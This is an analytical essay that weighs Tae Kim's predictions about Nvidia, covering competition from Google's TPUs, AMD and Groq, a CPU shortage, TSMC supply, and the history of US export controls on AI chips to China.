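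Huang replied that month that Anthropic had driven "100% of TPU growth", according to AI Weekly's summary in *When AI teaches AI, it teaches in secret* (2026). If so, Google depended heavily on one buyer, though Huang had an interest in making that claim. But by September, in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) were describing a growing customer base for TPUs, and they expected Anthropic to use more of the chips than Google's own AI laboratory by 2029.

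### The other premises of Kim's argument

Kim cited a Morgan Stanley estimate that TPU shipments had fallen steeply in 2025, but he gave no figure. He also said that Nvidia's GPUs had gained share over TPUs inside Google's own cloud that year. Past shipments are a poor guide to future ones when large orders have just arrived. The Economist quoted a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that Google would make about 3 million TPUs in 2026, nearly half as many chips as Nvidia. At a half to a tenth of the price of Nvidia's GPUs, those TPUs would be worth only about a quarter to a twentieth of Nvidia's output. That comparison understates the threat to Nvidia, because each TPU can replace a GPU that would have sold at full price.

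He also expected the next TPU to disappoint. He relied on a report in which the research firm SemiAnalysis said that Google had lost many of its chip designers and that the eighth generation would be only a modest improvement. Kim called the report "flaming bullish" for Nvidia, whose next GPU system, Vera Rubin, was due at the end of 2026. His reading was selective, because in the same report SemiAnalysis described Google's big push to sell TPUs to outsiders and wrote that the TPU "has long rivaled Nvidia's AI hardware".

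He seems to have been right about the chip, though. Google announced the eighth generation of its TPU in April 2026 as two products, one for training and one for inference. The inference chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, up from 192, but Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra already had that much in 2025. According to *TPU vs CUDA* (2026), production of both TPUs would ramp up only in late 2027, about a year after Nvidia's Vera Rubin. But a buyer may prefer a slower chip if it produces answers more cheaply, and Ibarra and colleagues reported up to 50% better performance per dollar for TPUs running finished models.

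Kim's premise about CUDA has held up least well. He said that moving work off Nvidia's chips was a huge undertaking and that most companies lacked the engineers for it. He described an unnamed start-up boss who tried Amazon's cheaper Trainium chips and gave up after crashes that nobody could explain. This explains well why an ordinary company stays with Nvidia, but it is less relevant to a laboratory that spends tens of billions of dollars on chips and can afford the engineers.

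AI is now doing some of those engineers' work. Anthropic said in November 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had cut the software work of moving to an AMD chip from up to twelve months to about three days. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports that the model wrote almost all the kernels, the small programs that do a chip's heavy calculations. The claim comes from the company that sells the model, and the three days covered only one step, prompt processing, for a single model. Three days is also too short to show whether a system will run reliably for months. Still, cutting the work from a year to even a month would make it far easier to switch chips.

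Customers may also have stayed for reasons besides CUDA. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that the biggest gains come from designing the model and the chip together. For example, DeepSeek designed its mixture of experts around Nvidia's Hopper chips, and TPUs struggle to run it. An AI that rewrites kernels doesn't remove this dependence, but the dependence can also help a rival once a laboratory starts designing its models around TPUs.

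Kim is right that programs written for old Nvidia chips run on new ones. This compatibility matters most to companies with a lot of old software. It matters less to the leading laboratories, which rewrite their fastest kernels for each new generation of GPU because the old kernels don't make full use of the new circuits.

His last piece of evidence was that Nvidia's networking sales had risen 162% in a year. Data centres usually buy networking equipment about six months ahead, he said, so GPU sales would soon be "off the charts". He was right, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue, then $57 billion, roughly doubled over the following year. But networking sales were a less reliable indicator than this suggests. Nvidia had just begun selling large volumes of the NVL72, a $3–4 million system that links 72 GPUs. It counts the links inside that system as networking, so part of the increase came from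 GPUs it was already delivering.

Kim was therefore right about Nvidia's revenue but wrong to treat the TPU as a minor product. Nvidia and Google could both grow because chips were scarce and buyers took whatever they could get, so Nvidia's doubled revenue doesn't show that it could keep its customers if they could choose freely. The Business Engineer's *The Agentic CPU Turn* reports that annual sales of Amazon's custom chips, including its ordinary processors, had passed $20 billion. That is still less than 5% of what Nvidia now earns from data centres.

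Stratechery noted in 2026 that Nvidia had begun to report its sales to hyperscalers separately. It said Nvidia was "fighting commoditization" among those customers, meaning that it was trying not to become one of several interchangeable suppliers. OpenAI also announced its own hardware that year. In December Kim had called it "a little aggressive" for OpenAI to compete with Nvidia, one of the partners that had made OpenAI successful.

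### Supply from TSMC

By March 2026 Kim had a different argument. In TBPN's *Why I Think Nvidia Is Perfectly Positioned In The AI Race* (2026) he said that Huang had seen the demand coming and secured memory, connectors and advanced packaging (the step that joins a GPU to its memory) early. TSMC makes Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia's GPUs, so a rival with a better design can sell only as many chips as TSMC will produce for it. Kim said Google was "dying to get" more wafers, the silicon discs that TSMC turns into chips. Nvidia can prepay tens of billions of dollars for its share. Kim also said personal ties mattered, noting that Huang visits five or six times a year and speaks at TSMC's employee day.

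Earlier that month, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) had also described a shortage of wafers for TSMC's advanced N3 process. Stratechery concluded from TSMC's results that the company's leaders did not fully believe in the growth of AI, which would make them slow to build more factories.

This argument is better than the one about CUDA, but the advantage it describes protects Nvidia only while the shortage lasts, and Google is one of the few other companies that can afford to prepay. The shortage also makes customers less dependent on Nvidia, because a laboratory that cannot get enough GPUs has to learn to use other chips. According to Stratechery, Anthropic turned to Google because it needed compute and Google had the most. Now that Anthropic has learned to use TPUs, it can return to them even when GPUs are plentiful again. In April, Huang still regarded the software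 and developers around CUDA as the "real moat", according to The Transcript Desk's *Jensen Huang*.

### The Groq deal

In the March interview, Kim said that Huang had "acquired" Groq, a start-up that makes chips for inference, then corrected himself to say Huang had acquired its assets and people. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire several of its leaders, as The Information reported, but it did not buy the company. The price was almost three times the $6.9 billion at which investors had valued all of Groq a few months before. The licence was non-exclusive, so Groq could still offer its technology to others.

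Groq's chips produce each word of an answer very quickly, which suits coding agents because each of their steps has to wait for the one before. Kim relayed Huang's estimate that Groq's chips could handle about 25% of inference, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin handling the rest. Kim saw the Groq deal as another case of Huang spotting where the market was heading, and compared it with Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox.

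It was also a concession, because Huang had argued for years that specialised chips such as Groq's and Google's were inferior to GPUs. One of the people he hired, Groq's co-founder Jonathan Ross, had worked on similar chips at Google. Kim's argument changed too. In December he praised Nvidia for offering one architecture for both training and inference, but less than four months later he called a combination of two architectures "perfect". Huang may well have made the right decision, but it shows that critics of the all-purpose GPU were partly right.

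### AMD's server processors and AI chips

Kim has also backed Nvidia's competitors, and describes himself as one of the earliest believers in AMD's recovery. He says that before AMD's shares rose more than tenfold, he correctly predicted that its Rome server processor would take market share. Rome went on sale in August 2019, but Kim gives no date for his prediction, so it is hard to say how early he was.

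AMD's share of server processor revenue rose from 2% in 2017 to 46.2% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Mercury Research figures in INDmoney's *The Dark Horse of the AI Supercycle*. Most of that gain came from later processors, and Intel's manufacturing delays helped. But Kim had picked the right company, and he was right about Intel too. He had called on it to cut its dividend, which it did by about two-thirds in February 2023.

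Kim has been much less enthusiastic about AMD's AI chips. In October 2025, AMD agreed to supply OpenAI and gave it warrants to buy AMD shares for almost nothing. Kim told TBPN that AMD was giving away part of the company. He warned that the deal might end up smaller than announced, because it would proceed one gigawatt at a time and AMD still had to meet technical targets for its MI450 chip. He did not say whether he thought the chip was good.

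### The shortage of ordinary processors

Kim expected AI agents to increase demand for CPUs, the ordinary processors that run most of a computer's software. Quartz estimates that the GPU does perhaps 90% of the work when a chatbot answers a question. An agent also uses CPUs to search the web, query databases and run the code it has written. On 30 March 2026 Kim told TBPN that a "massive CPU shortage" would last for years and that most investors had not yet understood it. He cited talk of three- to five-year supply contracts at Dell, AMD and Intel, and a statement by Arm's chief executive that AI data centres would need four times as many CPU cores as the year before.

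By then the shortage was well under way. SemiAccurate had published *What Is Causing The Industry CPU shortage?* on 3 November 2025. Intel warned of tight supply in January, and in early February Reuters reported that customers in China were waiting up to six months for some Intel processors. SemiAnalysis published "CPUs are Back" on 9 February, and UncoverAlpha made the same case two weeks later. Kim may have told his subscribers about the shortage before the end of March, but his launch post in February doesn't mention it. He saw the shortage earlier than many investors, though he wasn't the first, and his actual forecast was that it would last.

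So far the evidence supports Kim. TrendForce's *The Great Rebalance* reported that Intel and AMD were raising prices. AMD's data-centre revenue, which includes its AI chips, rose 57% in the first quarter of 2026 to $5.8 billion and passed Intel's for the first time. Intel gained less at first, probably because it could not fill its orders. In July Kim pointed out on TBPN that AMD had raised its forecast for the CPU market in 2030 from $120 billion to $220 billion within three months, though AMD sells CPUs and has an interest in a high forecast.

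By Kim's count, shares in the CPU makers had doubled since March, while Nvidia's had risen 5% to 10%. Buying CPU makers' shares after that rise was risky even when sales were growing. In its next results, AMD reported 50% revenue growth, but its shares fell, according to The Information's *SpaceX’s $7.8B Q2 Revenue, AMD Stock Falls Despite 50% Revenue Growth* (2026).

AMD and Intel will also have to share the extra demand for CPUs. Nvidia began selling its Vera CPU separately in March 2026, the same month that Arm announced its first processor. Kim didn't expect Arm's processor to matter until around 2030, and then mainly to companies too small to design their own. Amazon already designs its own Graviton processors, which have made up more than half of the CPU capacity it has added in the past three years.

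## Export controls and Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia can sell almost every AI chip it makes, but US export controls, which forbid certain sales abroad or require a government licence for them, have kept its best AI chips out of China since 2022. Kim has mostly discussed the controls in terms of Nvidia's revenue. Few public sources record his opinion of them as policy, though he may have written more for his paying subscribers.

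### The rise and fall of the H20

The Biden administration announced the first controls on AI chips in October 2022. China was vulnerable because it depended on the United States and a few allies for advanced chips and the machines that make them, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a CSIS history of the policy. Nvidia stood to lose about $400 million in sales a quarter and designed slightly weaker chips for China, according to Hetzner's *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* (2023). The rule covered only chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed only the data exchange. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on one of these chips, the H800. The government restricted these weaker chips too in October 2023. Kim's account of his 2022 warning about Nvidia doesn't mention the controls.

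Nvidia's next attempt was the H20. The US government rates chips by total processing performance, the number of operations per second (in trillions) multiplied by the number of bits in each value. The H20 scores about 2,400, compared with 15,800 for the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of the same generation. But its memory is about a fifth faster than the H100's. A model has to read its parameters from memory for each word it generates, so a chip with fast memory can be good at inference even if it calculates slowly. More than a million H20s went to China in 2024, according to a summary of an interview with Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank (TBPN Digest, *Institute for Progress researcher*, 2025).

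In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20. Nvidia announced a $5.5 billion charge for the chips it could no longer sell, and its shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading, Fortune (2025) reported. The final charge was $4.5 billion. In his clearest known judgement on the subject, Kim argued in Barron's that Nvidia would be fine. According to the summary of his article in The Week's *Chip wars*, Nvidia's long-term prospects in China had already diminished, and Chinese companies would soon have needed something better than the H20 anyway.

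Huang was far gloomier, saying in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025) that the ban was "deeply painful" and that Nvidia had walked away from $15 billion of sales, in a market worth about $50 billion a year. AI Gossip (2025) noted that Barron's repeated the $15 billion figure. It is unclear whether Kim wrote the Barron's article, but it relayed Huang's claim and is not evidence of Kim's view.

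In July the US government reversed its restriction on sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. In April it had told Nvidia that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer and that the restriction would last "for the indefinite future". Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025) reports that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the restriction had been a bargaining tool in trade talks with Beijing. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Guests on a Lawfare podcast discussed whether this amounted to a tax on exports, which the US Constitution forbids.

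Beijing pressed Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025. A 15% share of that revenue is about $7.5 million. Huang said that month that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95% to zero, as Ma reported in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (2025). Kim was right that the H20 had little future, but politics in Washington and Beijing ended its sales before Chinese companies had clearly outgrown it.

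### The H200 and Beijing's response

On 8 December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in return for 25% of the revenue (Wang and Delach, in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, describe the reaction in both countries). The H200 has more than six times the H20's rated performance. Under a rule of 13 January 2026, the Commerce Department would consider each licence individually, and Nvidia could ship no more than half as many H200s to China as it had sold to American customers. The Constitution bans taxes on exports, but the government could charge the 25% as an import tariff when the chips arrived from Taiwan for testing in the United States.

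Beijing was less eager than Washington had expected. In early January it reportedly told technology companies to pause their H200 orders (Nusca, *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*, 2026), and later that month it reportedly approved some imports. In March Huang said Nvidia had purchase orders and was restarting production (TBPN Digest, *Nvidia restarts H200 chip sales to China with purchase orders in hand*, 2026). But by May no H200s were known to have reached China (AI Directory, *China has not imported Nvidia H200 AI chips despite US approval*), and Huang told CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips (reported by eWeek).

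Wang and Delach found Chinese commentators divided over whether China should buy H200s to speed up AI development now or refuse them to protect the market for domestic chips. Beijing's hesitation suggests it wanted some of both. In his known remarks, Kim doesn't take a side on the H20 reversal, the payments to Washington or the H200 decision.

### How much Nvidia lost

According to Nvidia's annual reports, the share of its revenue that came from China (including Hong Kong) fell from 26% in the fiscal year that ended in January 2022 to 13% three years later. Sales there rose from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion, but sales elsewhere grew much faster. China accounted for about 11% of the $103.5 billion increase in Nvidia's annual revenue over the last two of those years.

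On 2 December 2025, Kim pointed out that Nvidia's revenue growth had accelerated to 62% despite the restrictions on China, according to TBPN Digest's summary, *Tae Kim on Nvidia's culture, the TPU threat* (2025). Growth was even faster a year later. The whole $50 billion market that Huang described would be equal to only about 11% of Nvidia's revenue at the current rate.

The shortage of AI chips makes the loss smaller still, because Nvidia can sell elsewhere most of what it doesn't sell to China. The H200 also competes for manufacturing capacity with Blackwell, the newer generation that American customers buy. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that some analysts worry that making H200s for China would leave US customers with fewer chips. If they are right, Nvidia's lost Chinese sales partly benefited its other customers, and Huang's $15 billion figure overstates what the company lost over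 time. Kim's reasoning will be less reliable when the shortage ends, because Nvidia would then miss sales in a large market that its Chinese rivals have to themselves.

China also remained more important to Nvidia than "zero" suggests. Nvidia reported $12.4 billion in revenue from China in the six months to July 2026, about 7% of its total, according to Wall Street Journal figures relayed by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The short seller Culper Research estimated that Chinese demand drove more than 20% of revenue in the previous fiscal year, counting customers outside China. Culper profits if Nvidia's shares fall, so its estimate may be high, but the official figure can miss sales to those customers.

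### The "international data center loophole"

Most of those sales involved remote access. A Chinese company could not import Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but it could legally rent them in a data centre in Malaysia and send its work there over the internet. Parekh reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was the main customer for about $2.5 billion of hardware at one Malaysian operator. In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote a rule requiring licences to export AI chips to most of the world, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

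In his post of 12 November 2026 on Huang's resignation, Kim wrote that the "media and political firestorm" might bring new restrictions on Nvidia, "including closing the international data center loophole for remote Chinese customers". Within days, the Commerce Department released a rule to close the loophole, and the rule took effect on 19 November.

The government had not announced the rule when Kim wrote, but The Information had reported in August that officials were drafting it (*Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*) and by 12 November that the Commerce Department was finalising it (*Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*). The House of Representatives had already passed a bill on the same subject. Kim was right about what would happen, but informed readers already knew it was possible. He was probably wrong to present the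 rule mainly as a result of the scandal, although the scandal may have sped it up.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. This is a low limit, since leading laboratories train their models on tens of thousands of chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Separately, most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence for advanced chips whoever their customers are, unless the buyers belong to American companies.

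A rough calculation supports Kim's view that Nvidia could withstand new restrictions. At the forecast growth of 70%, every $100 of revenue this year becomes $170 next year. If a fifth of that depended on China, as Culper's estimate implies, and Nvidia lost all of it and found no other buyers, revenue would still rise 36%, to $136. In a shortage, Nvidia would find other buyers for many of the chips.

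Nvidia's suppliers and customers are already feeling the effects. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. But the paper adds that a Chinese company can still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

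Kim's use of the word "loophole" suggests he thought renting chips abroad defeated the purpose of the controls. But one word is weak evidence, and the passage is about how the change would affect Nvidia's shares.

### Huang's case for selling and the case for controls

Huang's main argument is about CUDA, which becomes more useful as more developers write for it. He told Stratechery that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and argued that if they have to write for Huawei's chips, China will build a rival to CUDA and then export it. He also denied that a ban on the H20 could stop Chinese AI, and called anyone who thought so "deeply uninformed". Kumar (2025), who had less money at stake than Huang, made a similar case in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, arguing that the controls had only pushed China to build its own AI hardware.

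Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* accepts that the 2022 controls greatly accelerated this effort, but it doubts that Washington can now keep China dependent on American technology. Beijing obstructed purchases of the H20 and H200 even when the US government allowed them, which is good evidence for that doubt. Relaxing the controls therefore did not bring Chinese developers back as Huang had hoped. Huang can fairly answer that Beijing had learned from years of bans and reversals not to rely on American suppliers.

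Huawei has made progress, but it remains limited. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, published in 2025, forecast that Huawei would make millions of chips that year and then run short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. China was only beginning to produce this memory, and the United States had restricted exports of it to China. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, a former official on Biden's National Security Council, rejected Huang's claim that China was "nanoseconds behind" and argued that the controls were working.

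The security case for the controls is about how much computing China can use. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, discussed the H20 with Chris Miller in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*. He has argued that controls can limit how many models Chinese companies train and how many users or agents they serve, even if they don't prevent China from training a good model. This answers Huang's point that a ban would not stop Chinese AI, and it is why the Institute for Progress wanted to restrict a chip as slow as the H20. In *The H20 Problem*, published just before the April 2025 ban, the institute accused the government of failing to enforce or update its controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

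After the H200 decision, Miller went further, arguing in *Trump's Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports* (2025) that it endangered the American AI industry as well as national security. In *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026), Gregory Allen, who worked on AI weapons at the Pentagon, told Martin and Al-Waheidi that advanced American chips could threaten US military superiority. It is hard to establish from public evidence how much a particular shipment of chips would help the Chinese military, and people on both sides tend to sound surer than they should.

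Chinese companies' own behaviour is more informative. Fist estimated that about 100,000 restricted GPUs reached China through the black market in 2024. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips totalling more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there. They rely partly on trade statistics, in which China reports importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of that gap has an innocent explanation, because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it first ships them, and the figures include ordinary servers. But servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they contained AI chips.

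Chinese companies would have little reason to pay smugglers or rent machines in Malaysia if Huawei could supply all they needed. This undermines the claim that China can do without Nvidia and suggests that the controls do hold Chinese companies back. The smuggling and renting also show how much computing power these companies obtained despite the controls. Renting had an advantage for Washington that smuggling lacks, because Chinese developers kept using CUDA on chips outside China, where the US government could later cut them off. It did so in November, which gave them another reason to switch to Huawei.
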